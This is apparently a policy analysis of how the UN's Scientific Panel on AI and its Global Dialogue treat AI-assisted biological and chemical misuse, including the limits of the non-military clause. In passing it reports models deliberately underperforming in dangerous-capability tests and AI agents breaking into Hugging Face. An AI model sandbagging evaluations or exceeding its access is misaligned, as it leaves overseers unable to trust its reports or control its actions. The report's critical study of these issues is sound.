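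As a result, the Panel may examine how AI could help a terrorist but probably not how it could help a government's weapons programme. Governments have the money, staff and laboratories to use such help much more effectively, and secret State programmes were a central concern when the conventions were written. The Panel would also have to exclude the use of AI for the army's gas masks, which is harmless and permitted by both conventions.

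In practice, the limit to non-military AI may do only modest damage to the Panel's science. A model that can solve a difficult virology problem can do so for a student, a terrorist or a soldier, so the Panel could report a test of the model's abilities without mentioning military users. The Panel would have more trouble estimating who is likely to misuse the model and how much harm they could do, because a complete estimate would have to include governments.

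Civilian and military work on biology are also hard to tell apart from the outside. Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, operated behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. If a similar organisation used AI today, its work would look non-military until somebody exposed its purpose. Until then, it would be unclear whether the clause excluded the work, although the general-purpose criterion would apply from the start.

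### What the clause leaves undefined

Resolution 79/325 does not define "military", "non-military domain" or "military purposes". The earlier Compact and resolution 78/265 do not define "non-military domain" either.

The clause could refer to the organisation that built an AI system, the one that bought it, the person using it or the use itself. These readings often give different answers. Suppose a company sells the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry. If the clause refers to the buyer, the Panel may discuss the hospitals' use of the model but not the ministry's. If it refers to the use, the Panel may also discuss the ministry's use of the model to process pensions.

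Armed groups are also hard to classify as military or non-military. A lone poisoner has no military purpose in the usual sense, but some groups that governments call terrorists control territory, command thousands of fighters and take part in wars. A chemical attack by such a group could be a crime, an act of terrorism and a military operation at once. Intelligence agencies and border guards are similarly hard to classify, as is research on defences against biological weapons, which health ministries and armies often fund together.

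Even the phrase "do not refer to" is unclear. Read strictly, it would prevent the Panel from mentioning a military use at all, including to explain why the subject was left out. A looser reading would let members note that a civilian capability has military implications, as long as they did not analyse them.

The resolution does not name anyone to settle such disagreements. The Panel's members decide what goes into their report, and the co-chairs of the Dialogue choose its topics. A government that thinks they have gone too far or been too cautious can complain when the Panel briefs the Assembly, up to twice a year, or ask the Assembly to tighten or loosen the mandate when it reviews the Compact.

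## The Scientific Panel's first report on chemical and biological misuse

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) addressed biological and chemical misuse in four short passages of its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026. The members wrote that AI is making it easier to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that scientists still poorly understand how large the danger is. They also considered part of the subject outside their mandate because of its non-military clause.

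### The members and their appointment

Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 experts to the General Assembly, from more than 2,600 candidates according to Digital Watch. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. The co-chairs they elected are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

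Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She urged the UN to return to its core missions, naming international peace and security first. A terrorist who used AI to obtain a pathogen would threaten peace and security by almost any definition, so her argument is weaker on chemical and biological misuse than on AI in schools or offices.

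Ukraine objected to one member, the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading State-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The British representative asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. Such rules would be especially useful on a contested subject like biological weapons. The members described their first report as a broad consensus that nobody had to endorse in every detail, and they did not record any dissent, so readers can't tell whether a vague sentence reflects thin evidence or a compromise.

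None of the Panel's 40 members appears to specialise in biosecurity or chemical weapons. The Panel describes its expertise as covering core technical AI, applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and policy, ethics and impact. The members closest to the subject include Bilal Mateen, a physician who studies AI in primary healthcare, and Adji Bousso Dieng, a computer scientist who has applied machine learning to chemistry and materials. Their knowledge would help with parts of the problem, but assessing a weapons risk also requires people who know what past attackers tried and why most failed.

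The members could have consulted such people under resolution 79/325, but they had little time. They first met in March and finished the report within three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. They presented it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts.

### What the members wrote about biology and chemistry

The executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has only one word on biological misuse. The members warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". As an example, they suggested that novices might use AI maliciously in fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. This gives the subject a very prominent place, but the list puts misuse that could start an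 epidemic alongside financial crimes. Some officials may read only the summary, since the UN's page for the report offers it in all six official languages but the full report only in English and French.

The full report adds a little in section 3.4, on security. At the end of a box about hacking, the members wrote that advanced models pose physical as well as digital dangers and might help private individuals or groups spread "biological or other threats". They attributed this to "recent evaluation standards", but the source they cited, reference 229, is a review of research, the First Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues published in October 2025.

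The report addresses this misuse most fully in section 4.1, which lists seven subjects on which the members could not yet draw confident conclusions. One is the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors. The members wrote that, according to studies, AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. They added that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic remain poorly understood.

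The members did not name the studies. Only one of the seven entries has a reference, so the omission partly reflects the format. But most of the other entries summarize subjects the members had already covered with sources. AI and jobs, for example, are covered in the section on economics, while the only earlier material on biological weapons is one sentence in the box on hacking.

The entry also contains no finding about chemical weapons. Its title mentions chemical technologies, but its text is about bioengineered agents and pandemics. Two of the best-known modern attacks, the 1995 release of nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, would not fit that description, because neither a poison nor a pathogen that does not spread between people can cause a pandemic.

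In the rest of the report, biology appears almost entirely as a source of benefits. The members credited AI with speeding up drug design, vaccine development and research on antibiotic resistance. They also predicted that AI would eventually converge with biotechnology, but did not discuss what that might mean for weapons.

Their section on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, is similarly one-sided about science. It gives both risks and opportunities for cybersecurity but only opportunities for science, such as automated laboratories that have produced data on new materials more than ten times faster. In its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, NTI warned that malicious actors could use AI agents built for the life sciences to help develop harmful biological agents. These AI agents are getting better at designing experiments and interpreting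 data, and they are beginning to connect to laboratory equipment and robots.

The Panel's members wrote that they had concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and they did not claim to cover everything. That explains why a subject might be missing, but it also implies that they considered biological and chemical weapons less pressing than the subjects they covered at length.

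### The comparison with hacking

The Panel could describe a dangerous capability in detail when it had the evidence. Its two-page box on hacking focuses on what Anthropic's Mythos model and other new systems achieved within a few weeks of testing.

| | Hacking | Biological and chemical misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A two-page box and passages in several sections | Four short passages |
| Concrete cases | Flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg, Linux and Firefox | None |
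| Measured progress | Success on a set of 1,507 test tasks rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year | No figures |
| Developers' response | Access only for selected organisations | Not described |

Hacking is much easier to study than biological misuse. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, engineers can confirm it, repair it and publish what happened. Nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot enables a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use harmless substitutes and guess how well the results carry over. Publication is also riskier in biology, because a software company can repair a flaw before it becomes public, but there may be no quick repair for a weakness in human immunity.

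These are good reasons to leave out technical detail, but the members could still have included numbers. Without describing any agent or method, researchers can report how many people took part in an experiment, how much AI help they had and how often they succeeded. Governments need that information to decide whether the problem deserves more money than, say, fraud.

### How strong the evidence is

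Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of AI research. It came out in February 2026, a year after planning began, whereas the Panel had three months. Its contributors include Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Nicole Wheeler of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, both of whom have worked on biosecurity.

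The Panel's members cited this review repeatedly, on subjects from company testing to open models, but for biological weapons they relied on the older October update instead. RealKM (2026), a knowledge-management magazine, listed the review's main findings, including that advances in AI's scientific capabilities had heightened concerns about misuse in biological weapons development and that reliable safety testing before release had become harder.

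The two positions are compatible, although "heightened concerns" sounds more urgent than "poorly understood". A more capable model is a reason for more concern, but the size of the risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and whether they can do the parts of the work that a model cannot.

An invented example shows how much this second question matters. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice working alone has a 50% chance of completing each one. The novice finishes the project about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Now suppose a chatbot raises the chance to 80% on three steps that mostly require knowledge, but doesn't help with two that require practical skill. The novice then succeeds about 13% of the time (0.8³ × 0.5²). If AI helped equally with all five steps, the figure would be about 33% (0.8⁵). In both cases AI has lowered the expertise threshold, as the Panel wrote,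 but the novice is more than twice as likely to succeed in the second.

The Panel's report relies mainly on written tests as evidence of AI models' scientific ability, and such tests cannot distinguish between these two cases. The best models now answer around 95% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, up from 36% in 2023. A novice with a chatbot therefore has access to a great deal of scientific knowledge, but the score gives little indication of whether the novice could carry out the chatbot's advice.

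A better study would give novices harmless laboratory tasks, let half the novices, chosen at random, use an AI model and the rest only ordinary internet searches, and compare the results. But the harmless tasks may be easier or harder than the real ones, and volunteers lack a terrorist's motivation. The results also become outdated quickly. The Panel reported that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At a doubling every six months, a study published 18 months after its experiments would describe models limited to tasks an eighth as long as those the latest models could complete.

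In their chapter on evidence, the members explained a further problem with testing the models themselves. AI models may recognise when they are being tested and deliberately perform worse in assessments of dangerous capabilities, either on instruction or of their own accord. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Developers also hold much of the best information. The Panel noted that leading companies had begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' risk thresholds, and cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It did not mention that all three policies have thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons. The Panel also pointed out that companies set their thresholds themselves, without outside verification, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. This secrecy is probably one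 reason the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

The members were more definite about safeguards. They rated a developer's ability to limit misuse as highest for closed models, "but currently insufficient", and as almost none for models that anyone can download. They also wrote that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a company that tests its safeguards only in English could miss dangerous requests. The members did not apply these findings to weapons, though they are clearly relevant.

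At the launch of the report, Bengio was blunter than the text. According to the United Nations, he said science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He claimed only that such harm cannot be ruled out, which is consistent with the Panel's caution about the size of the risk, but his statement does place the burden of proof on those who think the danger is small.

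### Biological design tools

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and other general-purpose models, which the members named as their report's main topic. Biological design tools pose a different problem because their developers are often academic researchers who publish their work for others to use.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, discusses an experiment in which researchers used AI to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria rather than people, so the experiment did not create a weapon. But the ability it demonstrated exists regardless of the leading AI companies' safeguards. BISI concluded that policies focused only on those companies were unlikely to address the risks of open tools already in circulation. It also saw a realistic possibility that governments would develop separate rules for biological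 AI, perhaps using the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Panel's only general claim about specialised tools is that AI systems built for one task are easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose systems. It gives medical diagnosis as an example. The claim is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, because a regulator has to approve it and a hospital has to buy it. But a protein design tool that a university posts online may have no regulator or buyer, and the university may not know who has downloaded it.

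### How the Panel read its mandate

In section 4.2, the members quoted the non-military clause, which governments had added to resolution 79/325 in the last months of negotiation. Because of this clause, they wrote, they had not addressed military AI or lethal autonomous weapons, and they considered the risks of malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside their mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

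This puts in writing the distinction Bengio drew in June, when he told governments that criminal and terrorist uses were separate from military ones. It also fits the wording elsewhere in the report. The summary refers to "novice private actors", the box on hacking to "private actors" and the list of evidence gaps to "non-State actors". The report never mentions governments as possible makers of biological or chemical weapons.

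The clause does not mention chemistry or biology, so the members themselves applied it to those fields. They did not apply it to hacking, although armies and intelligence agencies employ many hackers. They discussed attacks on critical infrastructure over several pages without asking whether the attackers might be soldiers. They could have discussed a model's knowledge of virology in the same way.

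One possible explanation is that biological and chemical weapons already have their own treaties, while hacking tools do not. The members may also have wanted to reassure governments that had insisted on a narrow mandate. They gave no explanation beyond the clause and did not define what makes a risk military.

### Four cases

| Case | Under the Panel's reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon | In | The user is a non-State actor and the product is civilian |
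| A State uses AI in a weapons programme | Out if the armed forces run it; unclear if a civilian agency does | The members excluded malicious use in the military domain |
| An army laboratory uses AI to develop protection against pathogens | Out | It is a military application, although a lawful one |
| A university publishes a design tool that could also help make a weapon | The tool is in; military use of it is out | The tool is civilian but its users may not be |

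If a terrorist seeks a chatbot's help with a chemical or biological weapon, the Panel may study how much the chatbot helps, whether its safeguards work and what kinds of people might misuse it. If a government secretly gives the terrorist money or a laboratory, the Panel could still assess the chatbot's contribution, but perhaps not the government's, even if the laboratory made far more difference.

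An army's biological weapons programme is the clearest example of what the members excluded. The case is less clear if an intelligence service uses AI to find a poison for killing a dissident abroad. The service belongs to a State, so the Panel's entry on non-State actors does not cover it. But killing one civilian is not a military operation in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion may not apply either. The Panel could defensibly treat the case as inside or outside its scope. The Chemical Weapons Convention does cover it, because the general-purpose criterion makes the poison a chemical weapon whichever agency holds it.

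Protective work is not malicious, so the sentence about chemical and biological misuse does not exclude it, but the sentence about military applications does when the work is military. The Panel could therefore report that a civilian hospital had used AI to develop a treatment for a dangerous infection, but probably not that an army laboratory had done the same. It is less clear whether the members could cite a military laboratory's research on how well chatbots help novices, but they should be able to, because the military clause restricts the Panel's subjects and does not mention its sources.

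The members may assess what the design tool can do, how freely people can obtain it and whether it has safeguards. They would have trouble estimating the total danger, because the military programmes best able to turn a design into a weapon are outside the mandate. If, hypothetically, nine-tenths of the tool's risk came from such programmes, an accurate report on the remaining tenth could make the tool look much safer than it is. The members could avoid this by stating next to the estimate what they had left out.

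### Thematic briefs since July

The Panel can also publish briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports. In July its members named several possible topics: the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in space, quantum technology, legal systems and financial markets. The list, which they described as open, does not include biology or chemistry.

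By early December the Panel had published at least two briefs, neither of which was on the July list. The first, published on 21 September, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The second was about building countries' capacity to use AI, and UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed it on 20 November. The Panel's brief returns to the weaker safeguards in some languages, which UNIN's summary presents as a disadvantage for the people who speak them. These weaker safeguards could also help someone obtain dangerous advice.

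The September brief is a useful model for a brief on biological weapons. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explained that it had separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control over AI, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

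The panel's members had not taken that second step for biology. In July they said only that the risk is poorly understood, which a government could quote to justify postponing action. Yet the same report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which conclusive evidence may arrive too late for anyone to act on it, and this applies especially to a deliberately caused pandemic.

In September, the members also looked at how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage serious risks through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. They suggested that keeping AI safe may now be a matter of "collective security" as well as of how companies run themselves. The phrase is close to the language of the Security Council, and the members used it despite the non-military clause.

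The September brief followed a real incident that had already drawn attention, so the members could examine what had gone wrong. A brief on biological weapons would lack that advantage and would have to rely on laboratory studies, model tests and whatever developers were willing to disclose. The Panel would need outside specialists to judge that material, and it might have to leave some details out of the published text.

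NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* found that existing security regimes are not equipped to deal with AI-enabled biological threats, and recommended an official international forum to assess and address them. It also cautioned against rules that would unduly restrict beneficial research. The Panel could assess these threats, at least those from non-State actors, but it may not tell governments how to respond.

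Governments could ask for a biology brief, since the Panel's members wrote that they were ready to take on new tasks from Member States. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The members could also start on the brief before then without a request, because resolution 79/325 lets them choose their own subjects.

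## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Governments hardly mentioned biological or chemical weapons when the Global Dialogue first met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One minister listed biological risks among the dangers that AI was multiplying. The lead writer of a scientific report, who did not represent a government, gave the clearest warning about bioweapons. Afterwards, the two co-chairs reported four areas of agreement, none of which concerned weapons or deliberate misuse.

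### What the Advisory Body proposed

In recommendation 2 of its final report, the Advisory Body proposed a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would also voluntarily tell each other about significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond.

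When governments created the Global Dialogue in 2025, they agreed to hold one meeting a year, so risks have no separate session. The Dialogue is for sharing best practices and lessons learned, but its stated purpose and list of themes do not include incidents.

A separate meeting on risks would have helped with biological misuse, which is hard to fit into a two-day programme that also has to cover schools, languages and data centres. The loss of incident sharing probably matters less than it seems, because the Advisory Body proposed sharing only incidents that stretched a government's capacity to respond. If a company blocked a customer who was seeking help with a pathogen, the attempt would not meet that threshold. Officials would still want to know about it, especially if the same person had tried several companies.

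The Dialogue does not adopt rules or hold votes, so its influence depends on what participants raise and what the co-chairs record. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told participants in Geneva that the Dialogue was not a top-down platform and called it a new approach to international learning.

### The first session

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the session. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme combined government speeches with discussions on four themes, including the AI gap between rich and poor countries and "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Most governments had three minutes to speak before the organisers switched off the microphone.

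Guterres opened by warning about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared truth. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify their risks. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening day, he then acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but added that "AI does not respect that line". He went on to speak about the use of civilian models and chips on the battlefield, rather than about civilian chatbots that help people make weapons, and said his main concern was lethal autonomous weapons.

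The Scientific Panel then presented its preliminary report. Its co-chairs and seven other members spoke, and none mentioned biological or chemical weapons. The member who covered security talked about cyberattacks, AI systems that deceive people, fake media and environmental costs. Biology came up as a success story, through AI's predictions of protein structures.

The Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told delegates that the 40 members had built towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim. She described the report as the floor of their concern, not the ceiling. This is a sensible way to make a scientific report credible, but it tends to leave out dangers for which there is little evidence. The members had reached no confident conclusions on biological and chemical misuse, so it was unlikely to feature in a short presentation.

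### Who raised weapons or misuse

Ministers continued their speeches on the second day, as recorded in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is the transcript of that morning's discussion on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The table lists the statements from these sessions that came closest to the subject of weapons of mass destruction. Some of the wording comes from the UN's interpreters.

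| Speaker | What the speaker said | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | The speed of AI is multiplying "cyber, biological, democratic, and security risks" | Named biological risks, without explaining them |
| Iraq | AI must not be a tool for developing lethal weapons | Could include biological and chemical weapons, but the minister was discussing warfare |
| Germany | AI must not allow "dangerous misuse" | Gave no example |
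| India | AI governance must prevent misuse | Gave no example |
| Italy | Developers should prevent malicious uses, not chase after them | Gave no example |
| European Union | Criminals could use AI to damage power grids | Named criminals, but not these weapons |
| Lead writer, International AI Safety Report | AI may lower the barriers to severe attacks "with bioweapons or other serious weapons" | Named the danger directly |

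Nobody mentioned chemical weapons or terrorism in the ministers' speeches. The European Union's representative discussed biotechnology only to welcome AI that speeds up the design of proteins and drugs. The British minister described how her country's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and their safeguards, but did not name the dangers it tests for.

France's silence on biological and chemical misuse is the most revealing. Its delegate told the session on safe AI that companies were withdrawing models they considered too dangerous to put in anyone's hands, and asked for independent evaluation before release. The delegate's examples of risk were young people's mental health and learning, and election disinformation. France evidently took biological and chemical misuse seriously, since it raised the subject eleven weeks later, but it chose to do so at the Security Council, a forum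 that deals with security.

The subject got more attention outside the hall. On the day the Dialogue opened, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, was due to launch a report in Geneva on extreme AI risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists biological and chemical "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, among four dangers it describes as undisputed. Yet neither the American nor the Chinese speaker at the Dialogue mentioned it. Governments may privately agree that a risk is real but see no advantage in discussing it before 163 delegations.

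The choice of speakers probably contributed too. Most of the ministers were responsible for communications, technology or digital affairs, while foreign, defence and health ministries usually handle biological and chemical weapons. A telecommunications minister with three minutes to speak is likely to talk about broadband, skills and investment, which were also more urgent problems for many of the countries present.

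### What governments discussed instead

Unequal access to AI dominated the speeches. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for training, financing and technology transfer. Zambia spoke for a group of countries that cooperate on AI capacity-building and wanted the Dialogue to keep to its mandate and put developing countries first. Zambia's group also proposed that countries share risk assessment tools and data from safety tests, which could help prevent biological misuse if the tests covered it.

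Child safety was the other prominent subject. Guterres called on companies to pledge to test any AI system that children can access, block sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with a real person. Many ministers described their own measures to protect children online. Harms to children are already happening and have identifiable victims, whereas nobody could point to an epidemic caused with the help of AI.

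The session on safe AI included an argument about which harms should come first. Sam Gregory, the head of the human rights organisation WITNESS, said that people instinctively think of catastrophic risk when they hear the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy". He argued that the most widespread harm was already here, because people could no longer tell what was real, and he asked for the work on common standards to include information integrity. The International AI Safety Report's lead writer later argued that the risks of the most advanced systems were no longer speculative, and said that the recent attention to hacking should extend to other kinds of misuse, such as bioweapons.

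Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who led the session with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, took up Gregory's point in her closing list, which included information integrity and safeguards against deepfakes. Neither she nor Finlay mentioned bioweapons in closing. Gregory had asked governments to set up a working group before the next Dialogue, while the lead writer had described a danger without asking governments for any specific action.

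### Incident reporting

Several speakers raised incident sharing, although governments had left it out of the Dialogue's mandate. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry pointed out that no law obliges countries to report AI failures to each other, so the same failure can recur elsewhere before regulators hear of it. Bogantes Zamora proposed that countries make progress on compatible incident reporting, shared terms and comparable categories of risk before the 2027 session. The G7 was also discussing incident sharing that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

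A reporting system designed for ordinary AI failures might not suit biological misuse. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that reports should include the people harmed as well as the model involved. This makes sense for a biased hiring system or a false arrest, but the most useful reports on biological weapons would concern attempts that failed before anyone was hurt.

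Such reports would also need more secrecy, because a detailed account of how someone got around a safeguard could help others do the same. A Scientific Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, suggested a way to pool evidence about AI systems in general. Countries would collect information locally, and a trusted organisation would combine the findings while protecting confidential details. Governments could use the same arrangement for biological misuse if companies were willing to report it.

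### The co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs' four areas of convergence appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it;
- deep divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation;
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system;
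- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The first area's reference to risks is broad enough to include biological and chemical misuse, but it gives governments no reason to address such misuse. Nothing in the four areas visibly reflects Spain's remark or the lead writer's warning.

This is a fair result for a list of convergences, since a point that only two speakers raise is not an area of agreement. But the method favours subjects that affect many countries in the same way every day, and it works poorly for a danger that few ministers know much about, however severe. The co-chairs of a future session could correct for this by also listing serious risks that only a few participants raised.

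### Asking the Scientific Panel for a brief

The first session left the Panel and the Dialogue each waiting for the other to act. Bengio told governments that the Panel had made no policy recommendations because that was the Dialogue's role. Finlay said the next day that the Panel provides the evidence and the Dialogue provides the direction. But ministers did not ask the Panel to find out more about biological and chemical misuse.

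They could have done so, since the Panel had offered to take on tasks from Member States. The Dialogue has no formal power to instruct the Panel, but a government can make a request in its speech, several can make one jointly, and the co-chairs can record it in their summary. The General Assembly could go further and adopt a resolution asking for a brief.

No minister used a plenary speech in Geneva to ask for a brief on biological or chemical misuse. The European Union had come closest in June, when it suggested a brief on malicious use by non-State actors, which could cover biological weapons but also fraud and hacking. In Geneva the Union praised the Panel's work but did not repeat the suggestion.

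A useful request would be narrower than the Union's. Governments could ask how much current models and biological design tools help non-State actors, which safeguards work, and what developers would have to disclose for scientists to give a better answer. Limiting the question to non-State actors would keep it within the Panel's reading of the non-military clause, and the answer would give governments something more definite to discuss.

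### The November call and the 2027 session

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Two weeks later he warned diplomats in Geneva about AI and biological weapons. The framework could cover that danger if governments decided to include it.

Their speeches in July give some idea of how hard the negotiations would be. Bangladesh wanted a framework that combined binding legal obligations with ethical standards. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty. The American representative said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. Brazil and Indonesia supported cooperation but opposed a single set of rules for every country. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December,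 so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over coordination from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, which ran the Geneva session.

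Williams and Cha have more influence over the subject than anyone in Geneva did, because they choose the main topics and lead the consultations before the review of the Global Digital Compact. But the session will be back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for the development goals, which is likely to attract many of the same digital and development officials. If the co-chairs want a serious discussion of biological and chemical misuse, they will probably have to invite the specialists themselves.

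## Links between the AI bodies and the disarmament institutions

The UN employs specialists in biological weapons, but its new AI bodies have no formal tie to them. None of the 21 people whom the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed as its secretariat in July 2026 came from the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which houses the staff of the Biological Weapons Convention. Resolution 79/325 lets the Panel consult outside experts informally but does not require it to consult the convention's parties or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention's parties have spent four years designing their own scientific advisory body.

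### The Advisory Body's division of labour

The UN AI Advisory Body made this separation likely in 2024. In a footnote to its proposal for a policy dialogue, it suggested which parts of the UN could present which opportunities and risks. It gave technical standards to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), ethics to UNESCO and human rights to the UN's human rights office. The World Health Organization and several other agencies would cover uses of AI in their own fields. UNODA was given "regulating AI in military systems", both there and in a later footnote.

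That description leaves out UNODA's work on the Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council resolution 1540, both of which are relevant to terrorism that involves no military system. The footnote did not assign the misuse of civilian AI to any part of the UN. It only listed suggestions, so UNODA could still have spoken on other subjects, but it gave the dialogue's organisers no reason to invite the office's biological weapons staff.

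The members planned their proposed AI office along similar lines, as a small team close to the Secretary-General that would concentrate on civilian uses of AI. ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, would help lead its steering committee. The members included both weapons conventions in their chart of instruments that might apply to AI, but they did not give the people responsible for those treaties a comparable role.

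The plan had a practical advantage, because an office that stayed out of arms control could start work without waiting for governments to settle their disputes over autonomous weapons. But the members had criticised poor coordination within the UN, where AI governance is split among many agencies and none covers all of it. Their own division of labour left a similar gap around biological and chemical misuse.

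### The UN's organization chart for AI

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, does much of the work that the Advisory Body had in mind for an AI office, though no UN body has that name. UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* describes the office's work under three headings (science, policy and capacity) and includes better coordination across the UN among its tasks.

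| Body | Who runs or supports it | UNODA's position | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODET | Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill | Separate office, with no reporting line to ODET | Clear from the UN's structure |
| Scientific Panel's secretariat | ODET, with staff from other UN bodies | No seat | Documented in the Panel's July 2026 list |
| Global Dialogue | Two co-chairs, with ITU and UNESCO in 2026 and ODET in 2027 | No assigned role; it could attend if invited | Clear from resolution 79/325 |
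| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | ITU and UNESCO | Possibly a member | Unknown |
| Informal exchanges on military AI | UNODA | Organiser | Documented |

ODET and UNODA are each led by an Under-Secretary-General who reports to the Secretary-General. Neither office can instruct the other, so only the Secretary-General's office can settle any disagreement between them about who should handle AI-assisted weapons.

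Gill personally connects the two offices. He is a former Indian disarmament ambassador who chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, so he knows UNODA and its subjects well. That may make informal contact easy, but such contact depends on who holds the job, and the new Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 may choose different people.

### The Scientific Panel's secretariat and donors

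Nine of the 21 people on the Panel's list, including Gill, work for ODET. They handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. The other nine are rapporteurs: three from UNESCO, two each from ITU and the human rights office, and one each from the UN's industrial development organization and its Department of Peace Operations.

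Governments limited the Panel to non-military AI, but its secretariat includes a rapporteur from the Department of Peace Operations, which runs the UN's peacekeeping missions. The non-military clause therefore doesn't keep UN peace and security staff out of the secretariat, and there seems to be no reason it would exclude a biological weapons specialist from UNODA.

A rapporteur from UNODA could have told the Panel's members whom to consult about biological weapons. This would have been useful because the group had no apparent specialist in the subject and three months to write the report. A seat would not have given UNODA control over the report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat supports the Panel at its request and does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Even the drafting staff answer to the Panel on questions of substance.

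UNODA also had no part in selecting the Panel's members. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. All three had good reason to look for expertise in computing, ethics and development. UNODA might have asked for at least one biosecurity expert, but it might not have succeeded, because the 40 places had to be balanced by region, gender and discipline.

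The Panel's donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. The secretariat acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its work without their money and help in kind. Donors could also pay for biological weapons specialists to advise on a thematic brief, but they could not require the Panel to produce one, because its members may not take instructions from governments or anyone else.

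### The inter-agency group on AI

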